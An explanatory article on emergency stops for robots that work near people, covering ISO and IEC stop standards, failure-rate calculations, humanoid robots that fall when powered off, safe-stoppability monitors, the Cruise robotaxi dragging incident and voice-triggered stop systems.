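# Emergency stops for robots that respond to a spoken "stop" or to signs of human distress

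## What an emergency stop does

An emergency stop lets one person halt a dangerous machine with one movement, usually by striking a red button. Factories have used emergency stops for decades. For robots that work among people, take spoken instructions and run partly on language models (neural networks trained on text), engineers must also decide whether a shout, a scream or a raised hand should halt the machine. If so, they must either build that response into hardware or leave it to the software that decides what the robot does next.

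*Guidelines for Robotics Safety* (1987), published by OSHA, the US workplace-safety regulator, lists an accident in which a worker reached onto a conveyor with both hands to remove a badly formed part while a loading robot was still active. The worker's back was forced against the robot. Suppose that in such a case the red emergency stop button is on a post three metres away, and the worker shouts "stop". An ordinary industrial arm has no microphone, so only a colleague could respond to the shout, and they may not reach the button in time.

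A robot with microphones could react directly to a spoken "stop". Lawmakers and standards bodies, as much as engineers, have to decide whether it must. A second question is whether software can recognize the word in factory noise reliably enough for people to trust it with their safety. The third is misuse, since the word that lets a trapped worker stop the robot would also let a prankster, a thief or a television in the next room stop it. The answers depend on what kind of stop the word triggers, and engineers use "emergency stop" in a much narrower sense than most people do.

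### One action, then a latch

The narrow sense comes from ISO 13850, a short standard of the International Organization for Standardization. Its third and current edition, *Safety of machinery* (2015), has been under periodical review since October 2025. It defines an emergency stop as a function that a single human action triggers to avert or reduce danger to people, damage to the machine or damage to the work in progress. The function must be available at all times and override everything else the machine is doing, in every operating mode, but it must not impair other protective functions such as fire suppression or the release of trapped people. Once triggered, it stays in effect until a person deliberately resets it, and no start command may take effect before then. The reset must not set the machine moving. It only permits a restart, which somebody must command separately.

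ISO also requires the function to be designed so that a person can press the button without considering what will happen next. Someone who sees a colleague in trouble does not have to work out whether the arm is carrying a hot casting or what the neighbouring machine will do. The designer must work this out in advance and make sure that the stop creates no additional hazards. A robot that interprets a shout and then evaluates whether halting is wise delays that assessment until the emergency.

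The second edition of the standard, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2006), made mechanical latching compulsory, so that a pressed button stays down until someone releases it by hand. It also required "direct opening action", which means that the movement of the button forces the electrical contacts apart through rigid parts, without depending on a spring. Besides mushroom-shaped buttons, ISO listed wires, ropes, bars, handles and, in some applications, uncovered foot pedals. A person has to push, pull or step on each of these, and the definition of the device as "manually actuated" does not easily fit a spoken command.

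The first edition of ISO's *Safety of machinery* (1996) required a machine to stop automatically if its emergency-stop rope snapped or came loose, with an allowance for unusual sites such as open-cast mines. The principle is that a fault in the stopping device should itself stop the machine. A microphone does not naturally work this way, because a dead microphone gives the same signal as a quiet room. A designer who wants the same protection has to add a test that tells the two apart.

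An emergency stop that latches properly still leaves some danger. In one accident recorded by OSHA, an operator troubleshooting a metal-plating robot moved its arm into a position that triggered the emergency stop mode, which delayed the venting of stored compressed air. When the return mode came on, the arm jumped and jammed the operator's thumb against a structural member. ISO notes that an emergency stop does not count as protection against unexpected start-up. For repairs, OSHA's current manual chapter, *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, points employers to lockout, in which workers isolate the power and secure it in the off position.

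### Why it does not replace a guard

ISO classes the emergency stop as a complementary protective measure and forbids its use as a substitute for safeguards. In 1996 ISO called it a "backup measure". The reason, according to *Standards and options for e-stops* in the trade magazine Control Design, is that an emergency stop does not prevent anyone from being exposed to the danger. Somebody is already at risk by the time a person presses the button, and pressing it requires someone who has noticed the danger and has a hand free.

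In its model risk assessment, OSHA says that the main protection against any risk initially rated medium or higher should be a safer design or a safeguard, never just a complementary measure such as an emergency stop. OSHA describes an accident that shows why, in which a worker walked into the space of a running material-handling robot and was pinned against a post. It lists fencing that let a person in without triggering a stop and a badly placed post as possible causes, but not a missing emergency stop button.

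A spoken stop has the same limit, because even with perfect recognition it begins to work only after someone has seen the danger and spoken. It could reasonably replace running to the button, but not the fence.

### Protective stops, ordinary stops and pauses

A protective stop starts without any human decision. A person steps through a light curtain (a row of light beams across an opening) or onto a pressure-sensitive mat, and the robot halts. Because no one has to notice anything first, engineers can calculate where the sensor must stand. Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, a study by researchers at Siemens, give the standard formula:

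S = K × T + C

The minimum distance between the sensor and the hazard is S = K × T + C, where K is an assumed approach speed (1,600 millimetres per second for a walking person) and T is the total time the system needs to stop. C allows for how far a hand can reach through before the sensor reacts. For a light curtain that detects objects of d millimetres, C is 8 × (d − 14). If the system takes half a second to stop and the curtain detects objects 30 millimetres wide, S is 800 + 128 = 928 millimetres. This calculation doesn't work for a stop button, because there is no dependable upper limit on how long a frightened person takes to find it.

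Robot makers also treat emergency stops and protective stops differently once the robot has stopped. According to *Safety-rated Stop Function*, a page in Doosan Robotics' manual for its robot arms, a person can resume work after a protective stop by pushing the arm if the tool is inside a defined collaborative zone and the "nudge" function is on. ISO 13850 does not allow an emergency stop to be ended this way.

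An ordinary stop, the kind an operator uses at the end of a shift, goes through the normal controls, and the next start command undoes it. A software pause is weaker still, because the program only stops sending movement commands while the motors stay live, and the program may resume as soon as a condition changes. OSHA describes a service worker who cleaned the reflector of a light-beam sensor while a robot system was in automatic mode. The clean sensor signalled the system to resume its path, and the robot struck the worker.

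A paused robot and a robot in emergency stop look alike to a bystander, but only the emergency stop latches, meaning it stays engaged until someone resets it. The easiest way to make a robot respond to a spoken "stop" is to pass the word to its language model as another instruction, but this only pauses the robot in software. A later instruction, perhaps from someone who cannot see that a worker is trapped, can set the arm moving again.

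### Stop categories 0, 1 and 2

How a machine stops is separate from who triggers the stop, though people often confuse the two (Control Design). The usual classification of types of stop comes from IEC 60204-1, the standard for the electrical equipment of machines, whose latest edition is IEC (2016).

A category 0 stop cuts the machine's power at once. On a robot arm, every joint then brakes as fast as it can, and the arm may leave its programmed path (Svarny, Rozlivek and colleagues, *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces*, 2022). A category 1 stop keeps the power on for braking and cuts it once the machine is still. Doosan Robotics arms do this by default when someone presses the emergency button on the handheld control panel. Category 1 can stop a machine sooner than category 0. *The Latest on Emergency Stops* (Automation World, 2006) notes that a heavy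 machine without power keeps moving until friction overcomes its inertia, whereas powered motors can work against the motion.

In a category 2 stop, the machine brakes and keeps its power. J.B. Titus of Siemens gave Automation World the example of a stamping press that finishes its cycle after the operator presses a controlled-stop button, and then waits. Emergency stops are not allowed to work this way, because ISO permitted only category 0 or 1, with the choice between them based on the risk assessment. A machine under power stays still only as long as its controls keep it still, but ruling out category 2 is a problem for robots that fall over without power.

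Svarny and colleagues, who measured 2,250 collisions with three robot arms, found that the arms' own stop modes did not exactly match these categories.

| Category | Universal Robots UR10e | KUKA iiwa | KUKA Cybertech |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Only after a limit violation or a detected fault | Stop 0 | Stop 0 |
| 1 | None | Stop 1 | Stop 1 |
| 1, keeping to the planned path | Emergency stop | Stop 1 op | Stop 1 op |
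| 2 | Safeguard stop | None | Stop 2 |

On the UR10e, the emergency stop does not cut the power at once, and no outside device can request a category 0 stop. ABB, another large maker, uses different names. *Robot stopping functions*, a chapter of its safety manual, describes inputs for an "emergency stop", an "automatic stop" and a "general stop", and the installer can choose category 0 or 1. Anyone who connects a speech recogniser to a robot's stop input needs to look up what that input does on that model.

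### From button to motor

Safety engineers divide a stop into detection, evaluation and reaction. Ding and colleagues illustrate this with an example that Siemens published in February 2023 for its own industrial controllers.

In the detection stage, the button sends its signal to the controller over two channels. An input module compares the channels, so a broken wire or a stuck contact shows up as a disagreement. In the evaluation stage, a fail-safe controller, an industrial computer that checks itself for faults, registers the demand, orders the stop and blocks any restart until the reset. In the reaction stage, two contactors, heavy electrical switches in the supply to the motors, cut the power, which makes this a category 0 stop. Either contactor can cut the power alone, and the controller monitors both to detect whether one has welded shut while the other still works.

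Engineers grade such a chain by its performance level, a scale from a to e defined in the standard ISO 13849-1, with e the strictest. The grade depends largely on the probability of a dangerous failure per hour (PFHd), which must be below one in a million for level d and below one in ten million for level e. The calculation starts from the lifetime of the parts and also accounts for how much of the chain is duplicated, what share of dangerous faults the self-tests catch (at least 99% in the Siemens example), and how well the design resists a single cause that disables both channels at once.

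A dangerous failure in any of the subsystems defeats the whole stop, so their rates add up:

| Subsystem | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|
| Detection | 9.06 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Evaluation | 5.00 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Reaction | 1.45 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Total | 7.35 × 10⁻⁹ |

The total meets level e. It corresponds to one dangerous failure in about 136 million hours, or some 15,500 years, of continuous running. Among 15,500 such machines running day and night, about one a year would lose its emergency stop without stopping by itself. This failure could lead to an injury only if someone needed the stop before anyone found the fault.

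Ding and colleagues also give the result for the same hardware under a parallel standard, IEC 62061, where the figure for the contactors is five times as high and the total is 1.24 × 10⁻⁸. The order of magnitude is therefore more reliable than the exact digits. The calculation also does not account for whether anyone can reach the button. For comparison, Doosan Robotics states 2.87 × 10⁻⁸ for the emergency stop on its arms, which is level e, and 1.78 × 10⁻⁷ for the protective stop, which is level d.

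This calculation is hard to apply to speech recognition. A recogniser can miss a shout even when all its components are working, and its error rate is measured per shout, whereas a button's is measured per hour. As a rough conversion, suppose that people near a robot shout a genuine "stop" once a year and that the recogniser misses one shout in a hundred. That makes 0.01 missed stops a year, or about 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ an hour, which is roughly 150 times the rate for the whole Siemens chain and too high even for level d. The comparison favours the recogniser, because the Siemens figure counts every dangerous failure, including those that occur when nobody needs to stop the machine.

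### What "hardwired" means

People who want robots to obey a shouted "stop" often ask for the response to be hardwired, a word that once had a literal meaning for emergency stops. The glossary of *Industrial Robots and Robot System Safety*, an older OSHA manual chapter, defines an emergency stop as a circuit of "hardware-based components" that overrides all other controls and removes power from the drives. The 2002 edition of NFPA 79, the US electrical standard for industrial machinery, required a category 0 emergency stop to have "only hardwired electromechanical components", according to a long excerpt posted in the engineers' forum thread *lets talk e stops*.

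The same clause, however, allowed electronic logic, including software, if the system was listed for that purpose and electromechanical parts still made the final disconnection of power. Automation World reported that this opened the way for safety controllers and for emergency stop devices that share a data cable. The Siemens chain is a system of this kind, with a computer in the middle and contactors at the end.

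A stop can therefore now contain software and still count as hardwired. A hardwired stop acts through its own path, separate from the software that plans the robot's actions, so it still works if that software freezes or misjudges the scene. By this definition, a small dedicated processor that recognises one word and opens a contactor would be hardwired, however imperfect its recognition.

A programmer can write a fixed software rule that sets the robot's speed to zero whenever the speech software detects the word "stop", regardless of context, but this is weaker than an emergency stop. If the rule runs on the same computer as the planner, it fails when that computer fails. It also doesn't run if the speech software transcribes the word incorrectly. Instructing a language model to halt whenever someone shouts is weaker still, because the model has to apply the instruction correctly each time.

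Others use "hardwired" for a rule that no one can override, which concerns authority more than engineering. An independent circuit does not guarantee such a rule, since a technician can bridge the contacts of an emergency button with a short piece of wire. ISO 13850 does not require one either. The emergency stop overrides every function of the machine, but a person can end the stop by resetting it.

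Even in a single robot, the stop chain can be only partly hardwired. Ding and colleagues built a work cell for a Unitree G1, a walking humanoid, with a light curtain, an emergency button and a fail-safe controller, all separate from the robot's own software. The chain does not end in contactors, because cutting its power would make the robot fall. Instead, the controller sends a wireless message to a program on the robot's ordinary onboard computer, which triggers a standstill through the balancing software. The stop therefore depends on the software that makes the robot walk, although the button is as independent as any in a factory.

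## When stopping is itself dangerous

Ding and colleagues had a reason for letting the G1's stop depend on its walking software. Machine-safety standards assume that a machine is *fail-passive*, meaning safe once its power is off. A fenced-off industrial arm fits this assumption. When it loses power, whether from a press of the button, a blown fuse or a computer crash, its brakes close and it stands still, so its safety doesn't depend on anything continuing to run.

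A two-legged robot stays upright only by constantly adjusting its joints. If someone cuts its power in mid-stride, it falls, possibly onto the person the stop should protect. Its safe state is a balanced stance, which it can hold only while its battery, sensors and control software all keep working. Ding and colleagues use the term *fail-passive gap* for this mismatch between a stop that cuts power and a robot that needs power to stay safe.

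Nathan Bivans, technology chief of FORT Robotics, which sells safety systems for robots, warns in Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision* that such a fall may be more dangerous than the hazard that prompted the stop. Digit 5, a humanoid for factories and warehouses, weighs 284 pounds (129 kilograms), according to *Agility Launches Digit 5* (Koetsier, 2026). If its centre of mass drops 0.8 metres, the fall releases about 1,000 joules, as much as a 23-kilogram box falling 4.5 metres.

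### Stopping without falling

In the Siemens work cell, the G1 walks between two workstations along a conveyor, picking up and putting down a one-inch cube. The space is about 3 by 1.5 metres. The conveyor closes off most of the perimeter, and a light curtain covers the open side.

Engineers can calculate the failure rate of the G1's stop chain only up to the point where the wireless message leaves the fail-safe controller. The robot's onboard computer has no safety rating. The balance controller, the software that keeps the robot upright, is proprietary, and nobody has established how often it fails or what share of its faults a self-test would catch. Siemens' reference chain had contactors with a known failure rate at this point, but the G1 has nothing there with a known rate. The failure rate of the whole chain is the sum of its subsystems' rates, so engineers can't assign the chain a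 performance level if even one rate is unknown.

The G1's stop category is also uncertain. Ding and colleagues tentatively compare its halt to category 1, but they leave open whether and when the robot's power goes off. If the robot keeps standing under power, the halt fits the definition of category 2, which ISO does not accept for an emergency stop.

A humanoid can tip over if it halts too suddenly, so the designer has to find the quickest stop from which the balance controller can still recover. This depends on where the robot is in its stride. With both feet on the ground, it has a broad base and can slow down quickly. If one foot is in the air, it generally has to put that foot down where it can come to rest before it can hold still. A shout of "stop" can come at any point in the stride, so the safety calculation has to use the slower, one-footed case.

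Ding and colleagues list how long each stage takes, from a person crossing the light curtain to the robot standing still:

| Stage | Time in milliseconds |
|---|---|
| Light curtain detects the person | 11 |
| Input module registers the signal | 4–10 |
| Fail-safe controller runs through its program | 15–40 |
| Radio message reaches the robot | 30–39, with an upper limit of 192 |
| Program on the robot handles the message | 5–20 |
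| Robot comes to a standstill | 300–1,000 |

The robot's movement takes up most of the stopping time, so faster electronics would hardly shorten the stop. Ding and colleagues put the worst case at about 1.1 seconds, which is consistent with a radio delay of 39 milliseconds. The upper limit for that delay is 192 milliseconds, set by a watchdog, a timer that orders a stop if no valid message arrives in time. With a 192-millisecond delay, the stages add up to about 1.27 seconds.

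The watchdog also protects against a complete loss of the signal. To test it, the researchers switched off the wireless access point, disconnected its antenna, unplugged the wired link behind it and stopped the fail-safe controller, three times each. In all 12 trials the robot came to a balanced standstill within 0.5 to 1.3 seconds and did not fall. An earlier version of Digit relied on an external safety controller and would fall if communication failed, according to *Built for the Real World*, manufacturer Agility Robotics' account of its own safety work.

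Twelve trials are too few to establish reliability. A robot that falls in one stop out of five would still complete 12 stops without a fall about 7% of the time. The trials also covered only lost communication. Ding and colleagues left the robot's stopping distances and its rate of needless stops to a follow-up study.

A spoken stop could use the same kind of watchdog, which would halt the robot whenever the microphone unit stopped confirming that it was working.

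### How far away people must stay

The separation formula converts the stopping time into a distance. With T at 1.1 seconds, and assuming the same walking speed and light curtain as in the earlier example, S = K × T + C gives:

S = 1,600 × 1.1 + 8 × (30 − 14) = 1,760 + 128 = 1,888 millimetres

The curtain must therefore stand about 1.9 metres from the nearest point the robot can reach. This is about twice the distance needed for a machine that stops in half a second, and more than the length of the work cell's shorter side. Each additional tenth of a second of stopping time adds 16 centimetres. The slowest communication-loss trial took 1.3 seconds, which would require a distance of 2.2 metres.

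A walking robot can also approach the curtain while the person approaches from the other side. At half a metre per second, it could cover up to 55 centimetres in 1.1 seconds. Ding and colleagues limited this by restricting the robot's speed and the points it walks between. They use the calculated distance to justify where they put the curtain, but they do not call it a certified separation because T depends mostly on the uncertified balance software.

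### Predicting whether a stop will succeed

A humanoid might be able to predict when stopping would be unsafe. In *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to do this for the G1. The team came from Carnegie Mellon University and Siemens, and three of its members also worked on the Siemens work cell.

Their robot has a fixed fallback controller, a program that takes over when someone triggers the emergency stop. It drives the robot into an upright stance with both feet on the ground and the arms in a set position. This stance is the robot's *minimum-risk condition*, the least dangerous state it can reach when nobody can simply switch it off. The *safe-stoppability* of a state x, meaning the robot's posture, motion and position at one moment, is a probability:

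V(x) = Pr(the robot reaches the stance within a time limit, with no failure on the way | the stop begins in state x)

A failure is a fall, a forbidden collision or a joint moving past its limit. The robot counts as stoppable in state x if V(x) is at least α, a threshold the designer chooses. V(x) depends on both the state and the fallback controller, so a better fallback would make more states stoppable.

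Calculating V(x) exactly is impractical for a robot with 29 movable joints, and measuring it on hardware would mean letting an expensive machine fall many times. Sun and colleagues therefore use a simulator. In their method, PRISM, a simulated G1 takes an object from a conveyor cart, carries it to another area and releases it. They restart the simulation from selected moments in three such runs and trigger the fallback each time, recording a 1 if the robot reaches the stance and a 0 if it fails.

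A neural network then learns to predict these results. Each label records only one attempt, but the training error is smallest when the network's output equals the share of successes among similar states, so the output approximates V(x).

Most moments are easy to classify, so the network learns little from them. After each round of training, PRISM identifies the kinds of state on which the network makes its largest errors. It then samples those states densely and the rest sparsely from three new runs. The network trains again on the enlarged set, and the cycle repeats. The table compares the results with those of networks trained on evenly sampled moments.

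| Training method and origin of the states | Runs | Labelled states | Stoppable states classed correctly | Unstoppable states classed correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, simulation | 54 | 7,339 | 94.3% | 87.9% |
| Even sampling, simulation | 30 | 7,212 | 96.4% | 78.3% |
| Even sampling, simulation | 54 | 12,564 | 94.8% | 89.2% |
| PRISM, real robot | 33 | 4,099 | 70.0% | 94.1% |
| Even sampling, real robot | 20 | 4,169 | 82.2% | 88.7% |
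| Even sampling, real robot | 33 | 6,820 | 77.3% | 93.3% |

In simulation, PRISM performed nearly as well as even sampling of the same 54 runs while using about 42% fewer labelled states. About 28% of the evenly sampled moments in simulation were unstoppable, meaning that an emergency stop at that point in ordinary work would have ended in a failure. Sun and colleagues nevertheless describe such failures as rare.

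In most of these failures, the robot's legs were still and its upper body hit something during the stop. The predicted risk was highest while the robot was picking up or putting down the object. The fallback controller had no information about the surroundings, so a controller that took account of them could probably avoid many of these collisions.

On five new runs of the real robot, the monitor correctly identified 94.1% of the unstoppable states but would have raised a false alarm in 30.0% of the stoppable ones. Sun and colleagues consider this caution desirable because a missed danger is worse than a needless stop. But a robot that halted at every alarm would probably rarely finish its task. The researchers left connecting the monitor to the robot's controls for future work.

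The 94.1% is also an indirect measurement. The researchers recorded the states on the real robot but replayed them in the simulator to find out how a stop would have ended. The figure therefore measures how well the network agrees with the simulator, which may be wrong about when a real G1 falls or hits something.

Changes in the floor affected the monitor most. When Sun and colleagues raised the friction in the simulator, the monitor recognised 74.7% of unstoppable states, down from 88.8%. They explain that the robot's feet normally slip a little as it brakes, but stay in place on a grippier floor, so the robot tips over the edges of its feet.

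### Why an accurate monitor is not a certificate

Sun and colleagues used a more cautious threshold to raise the accuracy on unstoppable states to 99.4% in simulation, but the monitor then wrongly flagged 38% of the stoppable ones. They argue that a reliability above 99% satisfies SIL 2, a safety grade roughly equivalent to performance level d. Ding and colleagues, who include three of the same authors, are more cautious. They accept that such a monitor can reduce the remaining risk, but say that it does not by itself supply the failure rate and fault coverage that certification requires.

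The more careful view is better supported, because the 99.4% accuracy figure, like a speech recogniser's error rate, is not a rate per hour. Suppose a robot makes 60 picks an hour, each with one unstoppable moment, and the monitor misses one such moment in a hundred. It would then miss 0.6 an hour, while level d allows fewer than one dangerous failure in a million hours. Most of the misses would harm nobody, because nobody would trigger a stop at that moment, but the accuracy figure still cannot be used as the failure rate.

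Engineers know from endurance tests how long contactors last, and if one sticks, the second can still cut the power. But the monitor's error rate applies only to conditions like those in its training data, and a new floor covering may be enough to change it. A second copy of the same network would not help, because both would misjudge the same states.

If a worker shouts "stop" while the robot is in an unstoppable state, a correct prediction only shows that the fallback will probably fail, and continuing the task may still injure the worker. Sun and colleagues suggest a separate recovery program that first steers the robot into a stoppable state and then stops it. To the worker, the robot would seem to ignore the command at first.

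### Digit's changing stop

Agility Robotics has several times revised how Digit stops. The third generation had only a remote emergency stop, and the company then added the external safety controller. Later it gave the robot a dedicated safety computer that can intervene if the main control system makes a mistake. It also introduced a category 1 stop, so that Digit halts under control before its power goes off, or when it loses communication. Agility did not consider this enough to protect people nearby, and kept its deployed robots behind physical barriers.

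The company unveiled Digit 5 on 15 September 2026 as a robot that can work near people without those barriers, according to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026). Its sensors and software continuously scan for people, and the robot responds by "autonomously avoiding, stopping or assuming a seated position", according to the announcement quoted in Tangermann's *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (2026). Pras Velagapudi, Agility's technology chief, said the response depends on what sort of human presence the robot detects. Koetsier reports that early access begins only in mid-2027, so there is no long record yet of how well this works in ordinary workplaces.

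Sitting down makes sense for a balancing robot because it then has less far to fall. If the seated posture is stable without power, it is also close to the fail-passive state that the standards assume. But sitting down takes time, power and floor space, and a 129-kilogram robot lowering itself could trap a worker who has fallen beside it.

Keeping its distance is only a partial solution for a robot that has to handle things. At a session covered by Tech Briefs (2025), Agility's chief product officer, Melonee Wise, pointed out that mobile warehouse robots stay safe mainly by avoiding contact, while humanoids are useful because they touch things. Agility wants Digit to achieve "cooperative safety", which Wise defined as people and robots sharing a space without touching the same objects.

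A sensor triggers avoiding, stopping and sitting, so they resemble protective stops more than emergency stops. For stops triggered by a person, Agility has partnered with FORT Robotics, whose hand-held pendant lets a manager halt a robot instantly (Koetsier, 2026, *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One*). A worker without a pendant would still have to shout to the manager.

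Bivans, whose company FORT supplies the pendant, proposes in Machine Design that robots rely less on full stops and instead slow down, change route or pause in proportion to the risk. FORT has a commercial interest in such systems, but the reasoning is sound for a robot that detects someone three metres away, because slowing down early may make a sudden halt unnecessary. Slowing down is no longer enough once the robot is touching someone.

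### When the robot has hold of someone

A robot can stop as designed when a worker shouts "stop" and still leave the worker's hand trapped in its gripper. A category 2 stop holds every joint in position, and if this includes the gripper, its motors keep squeezing. Cutting the power may not free the hand either, because designers often make grippers keep their hold during a power failure so that a heavy part does not fall on someone.

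A fallback like the one in the PRISM experiments moves the robot's arms to a set position. If a worker's hand were caught in the gripper and the gripper stayed closed, the arm would pull the hand along with it. A better response is to stop the arm and then open the gripper, or let its joints go slack so that the worker can pull free. But opening the gripper is dangerous if the robot is also holding something heavy above the worker's feet.

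ISO's rule about releasing trapped people does not help a robot distinguish a hand from a workpiece. A separate command such as "let go" would give the robot more information than "stop" does, if the worker thinks to use it. A manual release that a colleague can operate would work even if the robot had understood neither command.

If an emergency stop cuts power to a care robot while it is lifting a patient out of bed, its arms will leave the patient hanging if they have brakes and may drop the patient if they don't. Freezing under power also leaves the patient hanging, perhaps in the position that made them cry out. Ding and colleagues mention that interrupting the G1 while it handles an object may leave the workpiece in an indeterminate state, which matters little when the object is a one-inch cube.

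When a patient says "stop" while a robot is lifting them from a bed, they are usually safest back on the bed. Lowering them by 40 centimetres at 10 centimetres per second takes four seconds, during which the robot needs power and has to keep moving. The designer would have to build this lowering into the stop itself, because a latched emergency stop blocks any new start command.

Lowering the patient is sometimes the wrong response. If the patient cried out because their arm was between the robot and the bed frame, lowering them would crush the arm. A carer beside the bed can see this more easily than the robot can detect it, so the carer needs a way to interrupt the descent. The carer also needs a mechanical way to lower the patient if the power fails.

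### The Cruise robotaxi

After stopping, a driverless taxi in San Francisco seriously injured a woman by moving to what would normally have been a safer place. On 2 October 2023, another car struck her and threw her in front of the robotaxi, which belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. Fortune (2024) reports that the robotaxi ran over her and stopped, but its software classified the accident as a side-impact collision. The robotaxi then began to pull over with the woman pinned beneath it and dragged her 20 feet (6 metres).

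Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical cause. According to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, Exponent found that the software failed to detect where the woman was, misidentified which part of the car had hit her and had the wrong location for the car.

*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086*, which the US road-safety regulator NHTSA published from Cruise's submission, explains that the collision detection subsystem could make the car try to pull over when it should have stayed where it was, which could increase the risk of injury. According to another NHTSA recall document, the subsystem in many cases made the car pull over out of traffic after a collision and in others kept it stationary, depending on who else was involved, where the impact occurred and how severe it seemed. The fault could arise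 when a pedestrian was low on the ground in the car's path.

Pulling over is normally reasonable, because a car standing in a traffic lane may cause another crash. Sun and colleagues use it as their example of reaching a minimum-risk condition. But if a car may have hit a person and its software cannot establish where that person is, staying put is the better default. Staying put when nobody is under the car blocks the road and may cause a second collision, but pulling over when somebody is there drags them, which is much worse.

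A latched stop would have kept the Cruise car in place until somebody deliberately reset it, ideally after looking underneath. A passer-by can also see a person under a car when its sensors have missed them, and a spoken "stop" would be one way to alert the car.

### Safe states for different robots

Designers can settle most of these questions before anyone shouts, as required by ISO's rule that people must be able to press the button without having to think. The word "stop" can then trigger different responses in different kinds of robot, and sometimes in the same robot at different stages of its work. The responses proposed below for robots that are holding or lifting people are based on the mechanics, and engineers would still have to test them.

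| Robot and situation | Hazard of halting at once | Better safe state |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed arm, touching nobody | Small, though the arm may leave its path | Standstill with the power off |
| Gripper closed on a hand | The grip stays closed | Arm still, then gripper open or slack |
| Humanoid, walking | It falls, possibly onto someone | Finish the step, then stand on both feet or sit in a clear space |
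| Humanoid, picking up or putting down an object | The arms hit something as they move to a set position | Balanced stance, with the arms still or withdrawing along a clear path |
| Care robot, lifting a patient | The patient hangs in the air or drops | Slow descent to the bed or chair, which a carer can interrupt |
| Robotaxi in traffic, no contact with a person | Another vehicle runs into it | Pull over, then stand still |
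| Robotaxi that may have hit a person | It blocks the road and may cause a second crash | Stay put until someone has looked underneath |

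## How a robot hears "stop", and how often it fails

Stopping a robot by voice takes several steps. Someone notices that something is wrong and says "stop". A microphone turns the sound into a stream of numbers, and a detector searches the stream for the word. If the detector finds the word, it signals the controller, which brakes the joints. Every step takes time, and a failure at any step causes a missed stop.

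### The speaker's own delay

People often take longer to speak than the robot takes to react. In *Mirror Eyes* (Krüger, Tanneberg and colleagues, 2025), a study from the Honda Research Institute Europe, 33 people stood at a table and told a two-armed robot to put a can or a bottle on one of two plates. They had to watch the robot and say "stop" if it made a mistake. The researchers had programmed it to pick up the wrong object or choose the wrong plate in two of every three trials.

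When the robot went for the wrong object, participants said "stop" an average of 5.5 seconds after it began the action. The average fell to 4.7 seconds in a second version, where the robot's screen-based eyes showed a reflection of the object it was about to handle. The fastest participant took 2.4 seconds and the slowest 12.7. When the robot chose the wrong plate, a mistake that became visible later, participants spoke after about 15 seconds.

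These times overstate how slowly people react, because timing began when the robot's program started, before the arm had visibly gone wrong. But the participants had nothing to do except look for mistakes, which is rarely true of a worker. Many of those who saw the reflections seemed to notice early that the robot was looking at the wrong plate, yet waited for the arm to move before they spoke. Someone who isn't sure that a robot is doing anything wrong may also wait.

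Sound takes about 9 milliseconds to travel three metres, and saying "stop" takes a few tenths of a second. But with the slowest participant's 12.7 seconds as the stopping time, the separation formula for light curtains would require more than 20 metres between the person and the robot.

### A keyword spotter that bypasses the language model

The quickest way to detect "stop" is a keyword spotter, a small program that listens continuously for a few fixed words and ignores all other speech. Lin, Xue and colleagues built one for drones that work close to trees, where the operator's hands and eyes are busy (*Normalise or condition?*, 2026). It recognises ten commands, including "stop".

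Every 100 milliseconds, the program converts the last second of sound into a grid showing how loud each of 40 frequency bands was at each moment. A neural network then scores each command from 0 to 1. The program averages the scores over three successive readings and acts on a command only if its average exceeds a threshold, normally 0.7, twice in a row. The smaller of the team's main networks needs about 3 milliseconds per reading on the drone's own computer, so nearly all of the delay, about 200 milliseconds, comes from waiting for the second reading. Lin and colleagues run the detector on the drone because a radio link to a ground station would delay "stop" further.

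*VoiceGuard* (Xiao and Cossovich, 2026) applied the same idea to a low-cost robotic arm beside a wheelchair tray. For an ordinary request, the user first says a wake phrase, "Hey Rudi". The system then streams the sound to a language model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which turns the request into a structured command. A rule-based program checks the command, and a vision-language-action model carries it out. This model is a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction in words into robot movements. "Stop" and "pause" skip all of these steps, including the wake phrase. A separate detector on a laptop listens for the two words all the time and signals the program that drives the arm when it hears one.

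In the test, the arm halted on all 20 stop commands. The median delay from the end of the word to the last movement of any joint was 210 milliseconds, close to the decision time of the drone's detector. Xiao and Cossovich don't report the slowest stop. Only lab members took part, running trained routines on a fixed tray. A study with wheelchair users is under ethics review.

The result would also be more informative with a count of false stops, since a detector that triggered on every sound would stop the arm 20 times out of 20 too.

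VoiceGuard's stop doesn't depend on the language model or the network, but it isn't hardwired, because the stop signal goes to the same software that sends the arm its ordinary movements. Kiangala and Wang (2022), in *An Experimental Safety Response Mechanism for an Autonomous Moving Robot*, came closer to a hardwired stop in a simulation where the spoken word "emergency" served as an additional stop input to an industrial controller. They assumed a long-range microphone with noise suppression, so they didn't address the hardest part of the problem, which is picking up the word from a distance and over noise.

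### Full transcription with a word filter

Another design transcribes everything people say and searches the text for "stop". Sangchai, Boonpun and colleagues (2025), in *Architecting Large Action Models for Human-in-the-Loop Intelligent Robots*, did this at Chulalongkorn University in Bangkok with a Universal Robots arm and AssemblyAI, a commercial transcription service. The system passes an instruction to the planner only if it ends with "execute". Saying "STOP" bypasses the planner and halts the arm until the user says "OKAY".

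The average delay was 1.41 seconds, nearly seven times VoiceGuard's median, although the two teams may not have timed the same interval. An arm moving at 250 millimetres per second travels about 5 centimetres in VoiceGuard's 210 milliseconds and about 35 centimetres in 1.41 seconds.

Sangchai and colleagues had three people read a list of about 30 commands aloud, and recognition averaged 98%. "Stop" appears only once in the list, so the published results show three successful detections, one per speaker. They also timed stops while the arm was moving, but they don't say how many. The release word is "okay", which people often say in conversation. It both ends the stop and lets the arm move again, two steps that ISO keeps separate. There is also the question of who should be allowed to say it.

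Transcription is slow partly because the software has to decide when a speaker has finished, a step called *endpointing*. *Casting Everything to Online API Services?* (2026), a survey of speech recognition in robots, lists endpointing and incremental recognition, which processes sound as it arrives, among the techniques for making robots more responsive. A stop filter should work on incremental output, because the robot should react to the word "stop" without waiting for the rest of the sentence.

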